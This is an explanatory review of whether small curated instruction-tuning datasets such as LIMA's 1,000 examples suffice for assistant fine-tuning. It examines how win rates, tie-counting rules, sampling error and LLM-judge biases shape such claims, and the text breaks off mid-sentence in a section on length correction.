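# Do small curated datasets suffice for alignment? How evaluation shaped the claims

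## What does it mean to say that a small dataset is enough?

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the parameters of a neural network until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. To make it respond like an assistant, developers then train it further on instruction data, which consists of example prompts paired with the responses an assistant should give. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

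Many developers then add a stage that uses preference data. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define each item of this data as a prompt x, two candidate responses y0 and y1, and a label that equals 1 if y1 is better and 0 if y0 is. The labels come from people or from another language model. One way to use this data is to train a reward model on the pairs to score any response, and then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It raises the probability that the assistant gives to the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a reference model, usually the assistant as it was before this stage.

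Researchers in this field use "alignment" to mean the work done on a model after pretraining. The word has a broader meaning in AI safety, where it concerns whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use the term "adapted" models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* to avoid the confusion.

The amount of data needed after pretraining matters for money and labour as well as theory. FLANv2, a collection of instruction data drawn from older language-processing benchmarks, holds more than 15 million examples, according to *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta AI and three universities, reported that 1,000 carefully chosen examples had produced a competitive assistant. They named their model LIMA, for "less is more for alignment", and the slogan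 became popular. Whether it is true depends a good deal on how assistants are evaluated.

### Two kinds of score

A test with reference answers is a benchmark whose items have a correct answer or a requirement that a program can check. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to computer science, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. A prompt that asks for exactly three paragraphs also qualifies, since a program can count them. On a four-option test a model gets 25% by guessing, so the test suite that Jha and colleagues used subtracts the guessing rate and rescales the rest, which turns 30% correct into (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. Scores are also too high if there is contamination, meaning that the test problems or near copies of them were in the model's training data. A safety test that only counts refusals of harmful requests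 gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so it needs a companion test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Most of what people ask an assistant for has no reference answer. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which can be good in many ways. Evaluators therefore usually show a rater two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The rater may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that compares two responses or grades a single one. In the paper, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, although LLM judges have biases, such as favouring long answers. The paper also reports that untuned base models could do about as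 well as chat models on conventional benchmarks, while people mostly disliked their answers to open questions. A model can therefore do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on the other, so results from only one kind are not enough to support a claim about both.

### The win rate and its ties

The win rate is the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's response to that of a comparison model. The definition is incomplete until someone says what happens to ties. Suppose that over N prompts the model wins W times, ties T times and loses L times, so that N = W + T + L. With ties counted as half,

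win rate = (W + T/2) / N.

With "equal or better" counted as success,

equal-or-better rate = (W + T) / N.

A win rate that counts each tie as half a win is lower than the equal-or-better rate, which counts each tie as a full win. With T ties in N comparisons, the gap is T/(2N), half the share of ties. If a new model wins 20 of 100 comparisons, ties 35 and loses 45, its win rate is 37.5% and its equal-or-better rate is 55%. The 55% can look like a narrow lead, but the model lost more than twice as often as it won, and its rival's equal-or-better rate is 80%.

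Real studies have this many ties too. In *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), three people compared two models on 160 prompts. By majority verdict, the model tuned on filtered data had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. The table shows both cases and adds a common alternative, which drops the ties.

| Rule | Formula | Invented set, new model | Invented set, rival | Human study of Chen and colleagues |
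|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties count half | (W + T/2) / N | 37.5% | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| Equal or better | (W + T) / N | 55.0% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Ties dropped | W / (W + L) | 30.8% | 69.2% | 65.6% |

In the human study the filtered model is ahead under every rule, but "preferred 59% of the time" and "at least as good 79% of the time" give very different impressions of the same 160 verdicts. Chen and colleagues elsewhere use a "winning score" of (W − L)/N + 1, which is twice the win rate with ties counted as half, so 1 means parity.

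Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a model's win rate against itself should be 50%, and that two rivals' win rates against each other should add up to 100%. Counting ties as half a win preserves both properties, which is a good reason to prefer the half rule. Under the equal-or-better rule, the rates in the invented set add up to 135%, and a model that tied every comparison with its own copy would score 100%. The equal-or-better rule is not dishonest as long as readers know it is being used. LIMA's headline figure of 43% against GPT-4 uses this rule, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4 on the other 57% of prompts. The practice continues. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the public leaderboard for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, reports both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties.

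The number of ties depends partly on the judging procedure. LLM judges tend to favour responses in a particular position, so researchers often run each comparison twice with the order swapped. If a response wins in one order and draws in the other, Chen and colleagues record a win, while the more conservative rule used by Zheng and colleagues requires a win in both orders and would record a tie. Jha and colleagues used a judging prompt that did not allow ties, and discarded only one to five prompts out of 300. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model with a fixed reference model on 805 instructions, gives each side half a preference when the two outputs are identical.

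All these counts estimate a win rate, the probability that the rater prefers the model's response, averaged over prompts and over the responses that the two models would produce. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects the preferences in the data, and weights prompts and responses by how often they occur, must be a win rate of this form, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. The theorem takes the rater's preferences as given. The win rate changes with the prompts, the comparison model and the rater. If raters like long answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. An apparent improvement that comes from the way of measuring performance, rather than from the ability at issue, is an evaluation artifact.

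### Four claims under one slogan

"Less is more" has served for at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The parity claim is that a model tuned on few examples matches models tuned on many. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim for DEITA, a family of models tuned on 6,000 examples chosen from a pool of 300,000. The paper reports performance "better or on par" with leading open models tuned on more than ten times as much data. A good test of parity would compare models that share a base model and a training recipe, since otherwise dataset size is only one of several differences. It would also cover whatever the larger dataset was supposed to teach, such as mathematics or code. Even then, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is no important one. With 300 prompts and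 no ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 56%.

The plateau claim is that adding examples eventually stops helping. It is about how results change as the dataset grows, whereas parity compares only two results. Zhou and colleagues make the plateau claim when they report that doubling their training set did not improve response quality, and conclude that prompt variety and response quality matter more than quantity alone. The right evidence is a learning curve for one base model and one source of data, with several sizes well beyond the supposed plateau and repeated random draws at each size. The measure also has to leave room for improvement. If a grader already gives most responses close to the top mark, the curve will flatten whatever the extra data do. Even a real plateau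 may apply only to one type of data, and a more varied dataset of the same size could still do better.

The selection claim is that a curated subset, meaning a small part of a larger dataset picked by people or by a scoring rule, works as well as or better than the whole. The standard example is AlpaGasus. Chen and colleagues started from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction examples whose responses came from an OpenAI model. They asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, and reported that models tuned on these beat models tuned on the full set. Testing the selection claim requires comparing the subset with both the full dataset and a random baseline, which is a subset of the same size drawn at random. If 9,000 random examples do just as well as 9,000 chosen ones, the full dataset was redundant and the scoring rule added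 nothing. Chen and colleagues ran a random baseline, but not every study of this kind does.

The AlpaGasus results are evidence against the plateau claim. Models tuned on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 examples that the filter kept did worse on each of four test sets than the model tuned on all of them, so more good data still helped. According to the paper, the examples that the filter removed were bad data.

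The manner claim, the most modest of the four, is that a small number of examples teaches a model to behave like an assistant, whatever it does for the model's ability. Jha and colleagues call this "style alignment". They tuned open models on LIMA's 1,000 examples and found that the responses tended to be longer and more often in bullet points than those of models tuned on a different, benchmark-like collection of instruction data. GPT-4 judged the LIMA-tuned models' responses better, but the other models did better on tests with reference answers. Evidence for the manner claim has to include both kinds of score for the same models, along with direct inspection of the responses, because the claim is that manner can change while ability does not. A high win rate alone is not enough, since one would expect it whether the small dataset had produced a fully equal assistant or had only taught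 the model to sound like one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis made it seem plausible that a small dataset could be enough. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, a base model has already seen text in every format, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation with people. They reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

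The hypothesis implies that a small dataset is enough, but a small dataset's success is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis. If raters like a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, that fits the prediction, but raters who respond mainly to format would like the model even if it lacked abilities that more training would have given it. Win rates can therefore support the claim that a small dataset is enough without testing the half of the hypothesis about knowledge and capabilities.

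The idea remains influential. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a dominant perspective on what SFT does, and cites the sufficiency of about 1,000 examples as support. It also remains in dispute, partly because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to fix this with a definition from information theory. For a given task and target score, they measure the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the score when it has access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough given access to a pretrained model. The program can contain a small fine-tuning set, a handful of changed parameters or a well-designed prompt, so the definition puts evidence from all these methods on the same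 scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short the program must be or how high the score, and study the trade-off between the two instead.

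## What did the LIMA experiment test, and what did it leave out?

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how much of an assistant's quality comes from pretraining and how much from later training, so they kept the later training as small as they could. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 examples, without preference data or reinforcement learning. People then compared the tuned model's responses with those of five other assistants. Zhou and colleagues released the paper in May 2023 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the same headline figures and conclusion about pretraining.

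### The thousand examples

The LIMA dataset was meant to combine varied prompts with responses in one uniform style, that of a helpful assistant. The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt | Average response | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | 117 | 523 | 17% |
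| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | 119 | 530 | 17% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit, WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 2% |
| Written by the paper's authors | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

Much of the curation concerned style. Zhou and colleagues sampled highly rated questions from across Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers, and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the response, changing "This article" to "The following answer". They selected Reddit examples by hand because Reddit users tend to upvote jokes over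 useful answers.

The researchers wrote 200 of the prompts and responses themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this consistent format improved the model's performance. They took the last 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language-processing tasks, and lightly edited some to match the rest.

The 1,000 examples were also partly the result of trial and error. An early version of LIMA handled many questions well but often ignored prompts that specified the structure of the answer. Zhou and colleagues then added six examples with formatting constraints, such as a product page with prescribed headings, and counted them in the final 1,000. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, the version without these examples wrote a generic plan under its own headings, while the final version used the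 five parts. The count of examples doesn't reflect the work of finding this failure and writing data to fix it. Zhou and colleagues name the effort of constructing such examples as the main limitation of the approach.

### Training, and choosing a checkpoint by hand

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, with 32 examples per update, which comes to only about 470 updates. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and pick the one that best predicts text it has not trained on. A common measure of this is perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better.

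As LIMA trained, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, which normally suggests that a model is memorising its training data. But the quality of its responses, as graded by ChatGPT, rose too. Because perplexity was a poor guide to response quality, Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using 50 development prompts kept out of the training data.

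Choosing a checkpoint on separate prompts is normal practice. But the same authors wrote these 50 prompts and 200 of the training prompts, and the choice rested on how good the responses seemed to people, which the final evaluation also measured. Zhou and colleagues describe choosing LIMA's checkpoint manually but don't mention doing so for the rival model they trained.

### The human study

The test set had 300 prompts. A separate group of authors wrote 250, inspired by their own interests or their friends', and 230 of these remained after filtering. The other 70 were titles of popular posts on Reddit's AskReddit forum.

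The five comparison systems were:

- Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues made by tuning the same LLaMA base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples;
- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that uses a reward model built from people's preferences;
- Bard, Google's assistant at the time;
- Claude, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic;
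- GPT-4.

Each system produced one response to each prompt, and the researchers collected all the rivals' responses in April 2023. A crowd worker then saw a prompt with two responses, in random order and without the models' names, and was told to imagine asking a "super-intelligent AI assistant" for help. The worker chose whether the first response was significantly better, the second was, or neither was. A tie therefore means that the rater saw no significant difference, which is weaker than finding the responses equally good. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, using the same instructions.

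Zhou and colleagues also checked how often raters agreed, using 50 comparisons. A pair of raters scored one point for the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them called a tie, and nothing for opposite verdicts. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time. Two raters choosing at random, each picking each side 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, would score 52%. Zhou and colleagues had also screened the crowd workers and kept those with the highest agreement, which may have raised the figure. Agreement was still well above chance, but the sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more or less than people agreed with each other.

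The table gives the human verdicts, the three ways of counting them, and the half-tie win rate when GPT-4 was the judge.

| LIMA against | Wins | Ties | Losses | Equal or better | Ties count half | Ties dropped | Ties count half, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 30.5% | 24% | 26.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 35% | 31% | 25.5% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45.5% | 44% | 40% |
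| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54.5% | 56% | 65.5% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 63.5% | 67% | 73.5% |

The abstract counts ties together with wins, which matters most in the comparison with Bard. LIMA's responses were "equal or better" in 58% of cases, but LIMA lost to Bard more often than it won. Excluding ties, LIMA won fewer than one in four comparisons against GPT-4 and fewer than one in three against Claude.

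As Zhou and colleagues noted, GPT-4 ranked the five rival models in much the same order as the human judges did. But it put LIMA further ahead of the two it beat and further behind the other three. GPT-4 preferred LIMA's response to its own on 19% of prompts. It rated LIMA's response equal or better on 34%, compared with 43% for the human judges.

### Sampling error with 300 prompts

Another 300 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different percentages. If a proportion p comes from n independent prompts, its standard error is

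√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the 43% against GPT-4, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 300), or about 2.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, either way, so it runs from roughly 37% to 49%.

The half-tie win rate needs a slightly different formula, because each prompt contributes 1, ½ or 0. With W and T now as shares of all prompts, the standard error is

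√((W + T/4 − (W + T/2)²) / n).

Against DaVinci003 this gives an interval from about 49.5% to 59.5%, and against Bard one from about 40.6% to 50.4%. Both barely include 50%, so the human verdicts alone don't show whether LIMA was better than DaVinci003 or worse than Bard. The paper's percentages are rounded, which could move these limits by about half a point. The other results are much clearer, since the interval against Alpaca starts at about 59%, and those against Claude and GPT-4 end at about 40% and 35%.

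Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving a confidence interval takes four times as many prompts. To measure a rate near 43% to within 2 points, an evaluator would need about 2,400 prompts. Sample size matters more when the models compared are similar, and most small-data claims depend on differences smaller than the one between LIMA and GPT-4.

These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were drawn from a larger population. They don't correct for differences between that population and what users ask, or for errors that raters miss.

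### What the comparisons could not separate

The study had no test with reference answers, which is a serious gap because its abstract concludes that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. To test that, one would want to compare the knowledge scores of the base model, LIMA and a model tuned on far more data.

A conversation printed in the paper shows the kind of error a preference test can miss. The model tuned on 1,000 examples writes that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon. Two replies later, in a more vivid version of the same story, Buzz Aldrin steps out first and Armstrong follows. A rater judging which essay better satisfies their needs might easily overlook this. Jha and colleagues later ran conventional language benchmarks on smaller open models tuned on 1,000 to 60,000 examples, and reported that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good performance on those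 benchmarks and when scored by an LLM judge. They used different base models, so their results don't show how LIMA would perform on those benchmarks.

The test prompts weren't fully independent of the training data either. One group of authors wrote training prompts and the other wrote test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" before the annotation, which led to "shared priors that can be observed in the data". They examined 50 test prompts and found that 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format. This probably helped LIMA, although nobody can say by how much. The commercial rivals had an advantage too, since, as Zhou and colleagues point out, their makers may have trained them on millions of real user prompts.

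LIMA was also compared with Bard, Claude, DaVinci003 and GPT-4, which don't share its base model or training recipe, so a gap in either direction can have causes other than dataset size. Zhou and colleagues took LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 as a striking result against RLHF, but the lead could equally come from the quality of LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B. These comparisons are mainly useful to a developer who wants to know roughly how good LIMA was in April 2023.

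Only the Alpaca comparison holds the base model fixed. LIMA won it clearly under both kinds of judge, but the two datasets differ in more than size. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's responses, whereas people wrote LIMA's, which were then filtered for quality and style. According to *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the average response is about 51 tokens in Alpaca and 531 in LIMA's data, so Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about five times as much response text. Models tuned on the two sets wrote responses averaging about 86 and 212 tokens, respectively.

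Alpaca was also a weak baseline, since the AlpaGasus results suggest that much of its training data hurt performance. LIMA's result is therefore good evidence that 1,000 carefully curated examples can beat 52,000 poor ones. Testing whether 1,000 are enough would require a comparison with a much larger set of equally careful examples at the same model size. Zhou and colleagues did vary the amount of one kind of data, but they used a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the responses.

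### Nardo's critique and the replies

Several of these objections appeared within weeks. In *MetaAI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo called the paper "straightforwardly misleading". Nardo had hoped the superficial alignment hypothesis was true, because it would suggest that tuning a base model on a small set of safe, competent responses could produce a safe and competent system. But Nardo found the evidence for it unimpressive.

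Nardo's main complaint was that the paper had no benchmarks. Users care whether an assistant can pass a medical exam or write code that meets a specification, and a preference vote on 300 prompts is a poor proxy for those abilities. Nardo checked the whole bibliography to confirm that there were no benchmarks.

Nardo also objected to grouping ties with wins, and estimated the results without ties. The method assumes that the underlying degrees of preference across comparisons follow a bell curve, and that raters report a tie when their preference in either direction is too small to be "significant". Against Claude, LIMA won 24% of comparisons and won or tied 46%. On a standard bell curve, these percentages correspond to points 0.71 and 0.10 standard deviations below the centre. The midpoint between them is about 0.40 below the centre, and 34% of the distribution lies below that. By this estimate,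 raters would at least slightly prefer LIMA's response 34% of the time.

The same calculation gives 29% against GPT-4, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca. All five estimates are within about 1.5 percentage points of the win rates with ties counted as half a win. Dropping ties gives lower figures against the strongest models, because this amounts to assuming that tied prompts would split as unevenly as decided ones. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, counting ties as half a win is the better simple approximation here.

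Nardo also argued that a win rate is an average, while developers use RLHF partly to make harmful or deceptive responses rare. An assistant that abused the user 10% of the time could still have a higher win rate than another if its answers were otherwise slightly better. Nardo added that the LIMA team had written most of the test prompts, and had run the 30 safety-related prompts on LIMA but not on its rivals.

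Some of the replies pushed back:

- One commenter noted that MMLU and similar benchmarks measure capability, which the training people call alignment is unlikely to improve. Nardo agreed that they weren't alignment benchmarks, and said they were examples of using the standard test for whatever ability one wants to measure.
- Another called the critique "a bit overstated" and guessed that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks. Nobody knows how much of a benchmark score comes from leaked test questions, and many benchmarks contain wrong or useless items.
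- The same commenter defended GPT-4 as a baseline. It was the best model available, so competing with it at all was much harder than competing with models trained on the same budget.
- A third objected to Nardo's further argument that a small tuning set can't rule out harmful responses, since the hypothesis doesn't claim that tuning eliminates them. Nardo answered that the paper's corollary, that a small set can "sufficiently" tune a model, leaves "sufficiently" undefined.

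Human evaluation on newly written prompts carried less risk of contamination than a public benchmark, because the prompts were unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data. That is a reason to use both, but it doesn't make up for the lack of any measure of knowledge in a study that draws conclusions about knowledge. GPT-4 was a difficult baseline, but that would be a stronger defence if LIMA had come close to it. LIMA lost 57% of the comparisons and won 18%.

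Capability benchmarks such as MMLU, which LIMA left out, could have provided evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. If tuning leaves MMLU scores unchanged, LIMA should score about the same as a model tuned on far more data.

### What the study does establish

A thousand carefully chosen examples were enough to make LLaMA 65B a usable assistant for ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues graded its responses to 50 of the test prompts and rated 25 excellent, 19 adequate and 6 failures. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%, and the researchers were grading their own model. On 20 prompts with no related example in the training data, they rated 9 responses excellent, 7 adequate and 4 failures. This suggests that the model wasn't just copying formats it had seen, but the sample is too small to show that unfamiliar prompts were no harder for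 it.

The multi-turn experiment is the best evidence for the manner claim. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation. In ten live conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then wrote 10 dialogues and adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment chains. They tuned a new model from the base model on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations starting from the same prompts.

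| | 1,000 examples | 1,030 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turns graded | 42 | 46 |
| Excellent | 45.2% | 76.1% |
| Adequate | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Failures | 15 turns (35.7%) | 1 turn (2.2%) |

The new model was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win all seven decided conversations by chance less than 1% of the time. The authors graded the responses themselves and don't describe hiding which model was which. Turns within a conversation also aren't independent. Still, a drop from 15 failures to 1 is hard to explain by lenient grading alone.

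Zhou and colleagues argue that 30 dialogues were too few to teach the model to converse, so the ability must have come from pretraining and the dialogues only brought it out. That is plausible for conversation, since the web is full of it and LIMA could already hold a conversation to some extent before seeing the dialogues. The experiment didn't test a skill that the base model lacked, such as difficult mathematics, where 30 examples might have done very little.

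## What does a model-judged win rate reward?

LIMA's main results came from human raters, with GPT-4 as a second judge. Many later papers relied on LLM judges alone. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 papers on tuning methods from 2022 to 2024, 8 of which reported only LLM-judge results in their main text. The value of those results depends on what the judges reward.

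### From prompts to a score

An LLM-judge benchmark needs a set of prompts, a judge, instructions for the judge, a rule for combining its verdicts and usually a comparison model. The table describes three widely used benchmarks as they stood in 2023 and 2024.

| | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions typical of what users typed into Alpaca's web demo | 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories | 500 challenging prompts from real users |
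| Comparison model | GPT-4 Turbo | None, if the judge grades single answers | An early version of GPT-4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Verdict | Probability that the tested model's answer is better | Grade out of 10 for each turn | Five-point scale, from much worse to much better |
| Score | Average probability | Average grade over 160 turns | Win rate estimated from 1,000 verdicts |

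Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe how they started with 200,000 of these prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo score each one for qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy, and sampled from the topics that scored well. The judge writes its own answer to a prompt before comparing the two models' answers, and sees each pair in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a ranking. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

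P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Bias can enter at every stage. The prompts determine which abilities count, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may lean towards technical subjects. Each of the three benchmarks also has at most a few hundred prompts, spread over a very wide range of topics, so it provides little evidence about any one ability. Yet the topics may not matter much. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models barely changed. Better models may be better at everything, or the judge may mostly respond to qualities that an answer on any subject can have.

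Feuer and colleagues changed one part of Arena-Hard at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and found that the comparison model and the judge's instructions affected the results most. One possible reason for the comparison model's effect is that a judge's preferences need not be transitive. A judge can prefer model A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, so the ranking depends on which of the three is the comparison model.

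Different judges also give different rankings. Li and colleagues had four judges score the same 20 models on the same prompts, and compared each judge's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena's voters. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo also showed signs of favouritism, ranking OpenAI's models slightly higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower.

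The judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers is the easiest of these problems to fix. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in only 24%. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead of judging each pair both ways.

Finally, the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Arena-Hard's five-point scale penalises a bad loss more than a narrow one, so a model that usually wins narrowly but sometimes loses badly can rank below a model with fewer wins.

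### Changing the style and changing the facts

To learn which qualities of an answer drive the judge's overall verdict, Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving that verdict. They evaluated several tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, the untuned base model, a much smaller older model and several GPT models. They calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The table gives the average correlation over four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

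| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The style score was almost identical to the overall score, but that doesn't mean the judges based their overall verdicts on style. A statistical analysis in the same paper found that one judge's verdicts on style, completeness and correctness mostly moved together, as if they reflected a single general impression. Style was also the last criterion before the overall verdict, which may have strengthened the link. The instructions defined style broadly, asking for varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and penalising formulaic lists. The low figure for conciseness is easier to interpret, since the instructions asked for concise answers and told the judge not to favour long ones.

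A second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the highest-scoring model in their tests and made four altered versions of the full set. For one version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the other three, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers with instructions to leave the factual claims alone. The judge then scored each version under the same instructions as before.

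| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with few distinct words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with a factual error in every answer, to about 15 with compressed answers, and to under 2 with sarcastic ones.

The changes weren't equally large, however. In the paper's printed example, the factual edit reverses one sentence of advice about formatting data, in an answer with half a dozen headed sections. The sarcastic version jeers in nearly every line, because the prompt asked for a rude tone that would annoy the reader. Many users would reject that answer too. The compression prompt asked the model to remove helpful tips and code comments, so part of the 63% may be a fair penalty for missing content. The experiment therefore can't show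 how much tone affects the judgments relative to accuracy in general.

A polished answer with one important error loses little under a model-judged win rate. One might expect such answers from a model that has learned an assistant's manner without gaining any knowledge. One example is LIMA's essay that put Buzz Aldrin on the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

The judge may have missed the errors, or it may have noticed them but not penalized them. An earlier test by Zheng and colleagues suggests that missing them is common. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten math questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Some of these were elementary problems that it could solve when asked directly, but the answers it was judging misled it. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution while judging, it made this mistake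 in 3 of 20 trials.

Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied judge bias almost entirely on Arena-Hard, used GPT-4o-mini for most of the rewriting, and tried only a few of the many possible changes, all in English. To save money, they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in the experiment with altered answers. They advise against concluding that every LLM-judge benchmark has the same bias.

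### Do judged benchmarks agree with tests that have reference answers?

The same paper compares the scores of eight leading models on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM use tests with reference answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
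| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two collections of tests correlate well with each other, as do the two preference benchmarks, but each collection of tests correlates less well with either preference benchmark. The table covers only eight models, though. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 is then about −0.30 to 0.89, and for 0.94 it is about 0.70 to 0.99. The intervals overlap, so the table is suggestive at best. Leading models also tend to be close in ability, which lowers correlations. The abstract's statement that LLM-judge preferences "do not correlate" with measures of knowledge, instruction following and safety is stronger than these figures support.

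Human votes on Chatbot Arena also correlate only moderately with the reference tests, at 0.65 and 0.68. If that holds with more models, much of the gap between judged benchmarks and reference tests comes from what people like in an answer, and the LLM judge widens the gap.

### Length bias and its correction

Length is the easiest of these qualities to measure, and researchers have studied it most. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for it because human raters in its data also tended to prefer longer answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's use as a public leaderboard showed that models could exploit the judge's bias toward length much further than a person's.

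To measure the problem, Dubois and colleagues changed only one line of the instructions to the model under test, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was also the comparison model, so its normal score was 50% by definition. It scored 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a comparison model b and a prompt x, the probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

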